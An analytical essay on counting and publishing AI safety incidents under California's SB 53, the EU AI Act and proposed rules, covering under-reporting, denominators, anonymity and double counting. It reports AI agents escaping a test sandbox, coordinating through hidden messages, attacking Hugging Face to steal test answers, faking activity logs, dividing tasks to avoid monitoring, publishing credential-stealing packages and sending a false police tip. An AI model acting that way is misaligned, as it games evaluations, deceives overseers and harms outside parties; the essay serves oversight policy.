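The same breach shows how an official count can be zero in a year with serious incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that OpenAI was giving AI agents a cybersecurity test inside the company in June and July. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and left secret messages for each other on a message board. About 1,200 of them found the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, in effect to steal the answers to the test. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

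OpenAI itself disclosed the breach and let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

California's Assembly held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The state's Attorney General has nevertheless announced an investigation.

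The agency's answer is understandable given the legal definition. No deaths or injuries are known, which rules out the categories for stolen model weights and loss of control, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Deception is the closest fit, because the agents falsified logs that OpenAI could have used to monitor them. The law exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it, but this was a test of hacking skill. To qualify, the deception must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and reasonable people could disagree about whether it did. OpenAI has also not published enough information to show whether the model mainly responsible exceeded the law's computing threshold.

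The EU's AI Office did receive a report of the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research organization LawAI, says the text of the Act may not have required one, because "serious harm to property" seems to mean physical damage. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A European count for 2026 could therefore also omit serious incidents that the public knows about.

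In November, the Governor of California cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If Cal OES publishes a count of zero six weeks later, both statements could be accurate, because the zero would mean only that the agency had reviewed no incident that met a narrow legal definition.

### Proposals to count more incidents

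OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face breach, but not an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else.

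California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also asked for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover cases like Hugging Face. The same day, GovAI recommended that reporting rules cover training, evaluation and internal use. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had already advised governments to start with AI security incidents.

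A bill now before the legislature would make some of these changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), introduced on 7 December, would expand reporting to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents and cut the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours.

LawAI has proposed the most detailed new definition. Developers would have to report certain events whether or not they caused harm:

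- unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, or their modification or theft;
- a model circumventing its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

They would also report near misses and anything else they considered materially important to public safety, public health or national security. *Near misses* are events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for monitoring them. An opinion article in Independent Australia proposes that Australia's AI Safety Institute keep a register of near misses and publish the lessons.

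Counting near misses would reduce the effect of chance. Two harmful incidents in a year are compatible with a rate of 0.2 to 7.2 a year, a 30-fold range. Forty near misses are compatible with a rate of about 29 to 54, less than a twofold range. But the number of near misses counted depends heavily on how hard each developer looks for them and what it considers close to harm, so the most careful developer could appear to be the most dangerous.

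LawAI prefers observable events because it is easier to establish whether a model carried out a cyberattack than whether it increased catastrophic risk. This is also a good reason for an agency to count LawAI's four kinds of event separately from those that developers report at their own discretion. A rise in the count of LawAI's events would be better evidence that models had become more dangerous than a rise in the count of discretionary reports.

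### Incidents that developers don't report

A wider definition helps only if developers follow it. At the August hearing, committee chair Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports.

An incident reaches the published count only if the developer notices it and then reports it. The expected count is therefore

incidents that happened × share noticed × share of those reported.

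Suppose 50 incidents meet the legal definition in each of two years. By the second year, developers have improved their monitoring, and their lawyers have become more willing to file reports.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 50 |
| Share that developers noticed | 50% | 75% |
| Share of those that they reported | 60% | 80% |
| Share reported overall | 30% | 60% |
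| Published count | 15 | 30 |

The count doubles although the models are no more dangerous. The coin-toss test again gives about 0.04, which correctly suggests that something changed, but it can't show whether the models or the reporting changed. If incidents had fallen from 50 to 30 over the same period, the published count would still have risen from 15 to 18.

Under-reporting also makes a count of zero weaker evidence that incidents are rare. If developers report only 30 percent of incidents, a year without reports is compatible with about ten incidents instead of three.

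Nobody knows what share of AI incidents gets reported. In the offshore oil program, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics received reports of only about half of the known valve failures. AI developers have further reasons to miss incidents. Matias and Zhang point out that developers can't easily observe what happens to models that other people download and run. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents. When an AI agent works alone inside a company at night, no customer is there to report a problem.

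Developers also have little incentive to look harder for incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some organizations a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports easier to file. LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by choosing not to look. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. If a developer first judges an incident too minor to report, it may not have the records to reconsider later.

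An agency can get some evidence about detection from the forms it already has. Because developers must file soon after discovering an incident, the time between the incident date and the filing date shows roughly how long the incident went unnoticed. If most of a year's increase comes from incidents that happened many months before they were filed, better detection is a likely explanation. The agency could say so in its notes, provided the statement passed the same disclosure tests as the tables.

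### Missing denominators

Even a complete count doesn't show whether AI systems are becoming safer, because companies may be using them more. Suppose developers have 10 incidents in one year and 20 in the next, while their AI agents' working time rises from 5 million hours to 20 million. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen from two per million hours to one. The number matters to organizations that agents might attack, and the rate matters to engineers who want to know whether their safeguards are improving.

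Use of AI agents is probably growing very fast. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of software tools for agents by early 2026, and that Meta's Muse, a system of personal agents released in September, quickly reached more than four million users. With growth like this, the incident rate could fall sharply even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

State incident forms don't collect this information, and it isn't obvious which measure they should use. Models are easy to count, but OpenAI's breach involved two models running as hundreds of agents. The number of users works for harm from public products, but agents in internal tests have no users. Hours of agent work are probably the best measure for internal incidents, although an hour with internet access is much riskier than an hour without it.

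Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that without a measure of use and an estimate of how many incidents go unreported, a rise in reports could reflect greater danger, wider use or more media attention. NASA gives a similar warning about its aviation reports. Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads in California must report their collisions, and the state also has records of the miles they drive. The researchers used this information to calculate incidents per mile.

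Developers may be unwilling to disclose how many hours their agents run, because the figure could reveal how much of their research they have automated. An agency could collect the hours confidentially and publish an index of the industry total, with the first year set to 100. If incidents rose from 10 to 20 while the index rose from 100 to 400, readers could see that the number of incidents per hour had halved without learning any developer's hours. One very large developer could still dominate the index, so the agency would have to check it for disclosure risk, as it would any other total.

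### Changes in who reports

The count will also change when the reporting requirement covers different companies. A company enters California's count when it trains its first model above the computing threshold, and incidents are no longer counted when developers switch to efficient models below it. To keep those incidents in the count, LawAI would require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, regardless of training compute. Bauer-Kahan's bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of defining it by revenue. This change would matter most for pooled risk assessments if the state continued to collect them only from large developers.

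When new companies start reporting, a statistician would normally compare only the companies covered in both years. With so few AI developers, this comparison would often reveal one developer's confidential count. Suppose five developers report 20 incidents, and the next year six report 26. If the agency added that the original five had again reported 20, everyone would learn that the newcomer reported six. The agency can say that its count covers one more developer, but readers will have to guess how much of the rise that explains.

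Letting developers follow a federal rule instead could reduce the count just as sharply. Under the section that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must first tell Cal OES that it intends to comply through a federal standard the agency has approved, so Cal OES would know who had switched even if it stopped receiving that developer's reports. In the invented table, the total would drop from 20 to 8 if developer A switched and nothing else changed. The coin-toss test gives a drop that large a probability of about 0.04, so a reader who didn't know about the switch might reasonably conclude that AI had become safer.

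The agency should at least say that some developers now report elsewhere. But if readers know that developer A has switched and assume that the other developers' counts stayed the same, they can estimate A's previous count from the drop. The better solution is for Cal OES to obtain copies of the federal reports and keep A in the total.

### Checking against public databases

Public incident databases provide a partial check on official counts. On 13 October 2025, the best known, the AI Incident Database, contained 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. It accepts submissions from the public and includes alleged harm and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues describe two others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development searches reputable news media for events that caused harm, and a repository called AIAAIC also includes events that could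 have caused harm.

These totals are much larger than any state's count will be, mainly because they cover all kinds of AI, including deepfake fraud and self-driving cars. A fair comparison would include only the incidents that involve frontier developers and resemble the legal categories. Even then, a public database can't show how many similar incidents remain secret.

Public databases are also biased. Abraham and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database contains too few minor events and too many high-profile ones because it relies on media coverage. For self-driving cars, it listed 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, drawn from 565 media reports, so counting reports instead of incidents would have overstated the total more than sevenfold. The average reporting delay was 170 days, so a database consulted in January will probably be missing many incidents from the previous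 autumn.

Judging which public incidents are serious is also difficult. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs a tracker that uses an AI model to classify the database's entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that counts close ratings as partial agreement. Several AI models matched the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts' independent ratings did, but a trend in "serious" incidents could depend on which person or model did the rating. The researchers plan to reclassify the whole database with an updated model, which could change past figures.

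Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone can't determine risk from such data. They propose that experts use the data to place each kind of harm in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The first phase, "no evidenced occurrence", means that nobody has observed an incident, though one may have happened.

An agency can learn more from public databases than outsiders can, because it can compare them with confidential reports. Suppose it has 12 reports from developers, and public sources list 10 incidents that clearly meet the legal definition. If 6 of those 10 are among the 12 reports, developers seem to report about 60 percent of incidents, which suggests a true total of about 20. This estimate is probably too low, because a developer is more likely to report an incident already in the news than one nobody else knows about.

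Publishing the result would require care. The companies involved in the ten public incidents are named, so "developers reported six of these ten" is a statement about particular companies. A company that had four of the ten incidents and reported none of them would learn that its competitors had reported all of theirs.

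## What an international assessment could do with the figures

Two groups of scientists are likely to want the published figures. One writes the International AI Safety Report. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations (2026). The UN panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027.

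### What counts as evidence

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first International AI Safety Report. Authors could cite work that had not been peer-reviewed only if it was of high quality. They had to be open about their sources and contributors' interests, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The process had to be open, with exceptions for government confidentiality and classified material. The rules did not address whether authors could rely on a document that readers can't see.

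The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on evidence published before December 2025. It puts an asterisk beside a reference if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors were affiliated with one. The references include many system cards, in which companies describe tests of their own models. Readers often can't rerun those tests. The report therefore uses claims that readers can't verify, as long as they can find the claims and see who made them.

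A state agency's annual report would meet that standard because it would be a citable document, even though the reports behind it are confidential. It would not get an asterisk, because the agency isn't an AI company. But every number in its table of developers' reports would come from developers' accounts of their own failures, and an author who cites the table should explain this in the text.

The UN panel's rules are less settled. Its leaders have to write them without guidance from governments or from the resolution that created the panel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. So they will have to decide how to treat confidential evidence. United Nations University (2025) advises scientific panels to use the private sector's knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. Pooled official figures are one way to do this, because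 the scientists get them from a regulator rather than directly from the companies.

Both groups want more evidence from inside companies. Bengio and colleagues found that commercial considerations often make it hard for developers to share their risk assessments, and that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell whether companies' precautions work. They thought it was too early to judge the effects of SB 53. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) observes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It recommends tracking AI systems after release and suggests sources including incident reports and "anonymized, aggregated AI usage patterns" from developers, so it seems willing to use pooled data.

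California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, which should be in time for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. The International AI Safety Report could miss California's report, because if another edition came out in February 2027 with the same kind of cut-off, it would cover only evidence published before December 2026. A Key Update could still discuss California's figures. Key Updates are shorter reports, introduced because the field moves too quickly for an annual one, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

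### Limits on sending reports abroad

In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, California's law lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or a developer's cybersecurity. The listed recipients don't include international bodies or foreign governments. The provision covers only incident reports and whistleblower reports, so the law gives Cal OES no explicit authority to send internal-use risk assessments even to the federal government.

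It's unclear whether incident reports could reach either group indirectly. The section doesn't specify whether federal officials could pass one on. New York's agency may share reports with other governmental entities, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, is a government body. But New York's rule may not extend to foreign governments, and the International AI Safety Report couldn't cite a confidential report anyway. Unless a developer agrees to share more, the annual report may be the only part of California's evidence that reaches either group.

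### Which questions a pooled figure can answer

**Has this kind of incident happened?** Pooled figures are best suited to this question, because a range of "1 to 9" shows as well as an exact count that something has happened at least once. Knowing this would be valuable because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the evidence for some risks still comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

Authors would have to check how the agency defines its categories, though. The 2026 edition uses "loss of control" to mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and concluded that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. California's category requires a death or an injury, but the loss of control doesn't have to be lasting. Copying "1 to 9 losses of control" into a chapter that uses the 2026 definition would make the incidents sound far worse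 than they may have been.

**How often do incidents happen, and are they becoming more common?** The total number of reported incidents gives a rough minimum for how many meet the legal definition. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for manipulation as "documented but not yet widespread". A pooled count could show that such incidents have been documented, but showing that they aren't widespread would also require knowing how many developers miss or don't report. Identifying a trend requires several years of figures under the same definition, and even then, large changes in small counts can be due to chance.

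Totals by legal type can't show why incidents happen or which safeguards fail. Hoefer argues that a collection of incident reports could show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which behaviors look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. For that, scientists would need the contents of the reports, or at least a summary of causes, and California's form has no question about safeguards.

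Federal guidance from October 2026 is much more demanding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies advise developers to preserve logs, find the root cause of each incident and write a report on it. The guidance covers incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses. Scientists could learn a lot about safeguards from a pooled summary of such reports. But the guidance is voluntary, so they would also need to know how many developers had followed it.

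**How does one developer compare with another?** Pooled figures can't answer this, because the agency designs them to hide it.

The table suggests wording for each case. The figures are invented.

| Published figure | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: 1 to 9 | Developers reported at least one loss of control that killed or injured someone. | AI systems have escaped human control. |
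| Loss of control: 0, with a reply from every developer | Developers said they knew of no incident that met the legal definition. | No loss of control occurred. |
| 20 incidents in a year | Developers reported 20 incidents. They may have missed or not reported others. | Frontier AI causes 20 serious incidents a year. |
| 15 incidents, then 30 | Reported incidents doubled. Better detection could explain some or all of the rise. | Frontier AI became twice as dangerous. |
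| At least three developers reported agents dividing tasks to avoid monitoring | This problem has occurred at several developers. | Monitoring doesn't work. |
| 20 incidents among five developers | No statement about any one developer. | A typical developer had four incidents. |

### Counting the same incident twice

Suppose developers report the same 20 incidents to California, New York and Illinois, and 26 to the EU, which defines incidents more broadly. An author who added the four totals would get 86, but if the EU's 26 include the other 20, there were only 26 incidents.

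If the author has only the totals, the number of separate incidents could be anywhere from the largest total to the sum of all of them, in this case from 26 to 86. Even that range assumes that every government counts repeated failures the same way.

Adding national totals will become more misleading as more countries collect reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want a report when a model causes serious harm within their borders. If a fault in one product hurt people in ten countries, the sum could count that fault ten times.

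The UN panel mentions public incident databases kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Developers may also have reported some of those incidents to a regulator, so an assessment that added the databases' totals to official ones could count some incidents twice.

Duplicate reports can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If three states each publish a total of about 20 based on the same developers' reports, the similar totals don't independently confirm the number, and all three would omit any incident the developers missed. Differences between totals can also mislead, because two governments with different definitions can publish different numbers without either making a mistake.

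Agencies could prevent much of this double counting by asking developers to put the same reference number on every report about an incident. The agencies would keep the numbers confidential and use them to publish one joint total without duplicates. Until they do, an author should cite one government's total and say that other governments probably received many of the same reports. Among the three states, New York may have the most complete total, because developers that report under a federal rule must still send the state copies.

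### The dispute over anonymity

Supporters of anonymous figures argue that developers will be more candid if the public can't identify them. The best evidence comes from MIT's trial of encrypted data sharing, which obtained the kind of data on cyberattacks that many companies had refused to share. But that trial was voluntary, and confidentiality seems to help less when reporting is compulsory, since offshore oil companies left many valve failures out of their confidential reports.

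Critics can reply that developers are cautious mainly because a plaintiff or prosecutor might obtain the confidential original, and leaving their names out of an annual report doesn't prevent that. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection if they reported early and candidly. This protection might encourage candor more than anonymity does.

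The need to protect trade secrets, which supporters of anonymity also cite, is a poor argument against naming developers in published counts. Pooling protects secrets mainly by removing technical detail, and a named count doesn't contain that detail either. Nobody could copy a training method from "Developer A reported 12 incidents" or from a pooled total of 20. The main risk of a named count is to the developer's reputation.

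The critics' strongest objection is that anonymity protects the worst performer. Suppose A's incidents rise from 12 to 16 in the second year, while the other four developers cut their combined incidents from 8 to 4, so the total stays at 20.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Result with p at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Publish |
| Second year | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Publish |
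| Third year | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Withhold |

The published total stays at 20 and the average at four, so readers would see no change, although A is getting worse and everyone else is improving. In the third year, A has 18 of the 20 incidents. B could then estimate A's figure to within one incident, so the agency has to withhold the total. The rule therefore protects A more as A's share of the total grows. The agency could warn readers in the first year that one developer had more than half of the incidents, but B would then know that this developer had between 11 and 15, a narrow range around A's 12.

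Supporters reply that the regulator still sees A's reports and that state lawyers can act on them. This is less persuasive to anyone outside the state. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that most countries depend on AI systems they can't inspect or audit, and a foreign health ministry choosing between models from A and C couldn't use a total of 20 to compare them. Supporters also reply that A may have more incidents because it looks harder for them, in which case naming it would punish the most careful developer. That is a good reason to publish a developer's monitoring practices beside its count.

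Critics also object that nobody can check an anonymous figure. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Once people know which company's agents were involved, they can look for more evidence, as researchers did after exposing OpenAI's agents on a German wiki. They could not have done that from a published figure such as "1 to 9 losses of control". Supporters can answer that a state auditor could check the figures on the public's behalf. An auditor could find arithmetic errors and misclassified reports, but would be unlikely to discover an incident that a developer did not report.

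The critics have the better case when an incident harmed outsiders or is already public, because naming the developer then reveals less and lets other people investigate. The supporters' case is stronger for near misses inside a company, which often only the developer knows about. If the developer disclosed less about them, regulators and scientists would have no other source.

### Three alternatives

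An assessment could also use reports that name developers, confidential evidence that only a few of its authors see, or incidents that companies choose to disclose.

| | Confidentiality | Detail | Can readers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled figures | High, if the agency tests them well | Low | Not directly, though an auditor could |
| Named publication | Low | As much as the law requires | Partly, by comparing accounts from victims and researchers |
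| Confidential access for a few authors | High, unless someone leaks | High for those authors, low for readers | No |
| Voluntary disclosure | The company chooses | Often high, but only for some incidents | Partly, as with named publication |

**Named publication** is best for comparing developers and seeing whether a particular one is improving. It would also show whether a rise in the industry's total came from one company or several. Its main drawback is that developers might interpret the legal definition more narrowly to avoid appearing in the report. Only New York and Illinois seem able to include named counts in their annual reports, and they could start with incidents that developers have already made public.

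Confidential access is best for finding out why incidents happen and which safeguards fail. A few authors would read the original reports and publish general conclusions. METR worked in a similar way at Anthropic.

Letting only selected readers see the confidential evidence would fit awkwardly with a large international assessment. Under the 2024 rules, members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel could record their disagreement in a footnote or an appendix. A member who hadn't seen the evidence would have little basis for agreeing or disagreeing. Choosing the readers would also be difficult. The UN panel has members from the United States, China and Russia, and California officials must consider national security before they share a report. If the officials accepted only readers whom the US government trusted, other countries might not trust the conclusions.

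Readers would also want to know whether those authors had financial ties to developers. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* compares how other scientific bodies handle such ties. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel has a committee review them confidentially. Public declarations seem safer for people who will read several competitors' secrets.

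A more practical option is a smaller task, in which two or three of the authors could compare the agency's draft with the original reports and state publicly whether its ranges and descriptions were accurate. Readers would still have to trust them, but only on that point. Even this would probably require the developers' consent or a change in California's law, which doesn't list an international body as a recipient.

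Voluntary disclosure is best for explaining how an incident unfolded. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. These dates show how long the problem went unnoticed, which California's form doesn't cover. The police were also able to respond, and they criticized the delay. A pooled count would include none of these details.

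Companies choose which incidents to disclose and how thoroughly to investigate them. GovAI says that the limited scope of voluntary investigations, including the one into the Hugging Face breach, left important questions unanswered. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. An author can use disclosed cases to explain how a failure happens, but a rise in their number may mean only that a company has become more open.

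Pooled figures can show how many incidents companies have not made public. Suppose developers publicly describe eight incidents that clearly meet the legal definition, and the agency reports a total of 20 for the same period. Then at least 12 incidents were not made public, which nobody could learn from the companies' own accounts. Before publishing the total, the agency would have to test the 12 as a separate figure.
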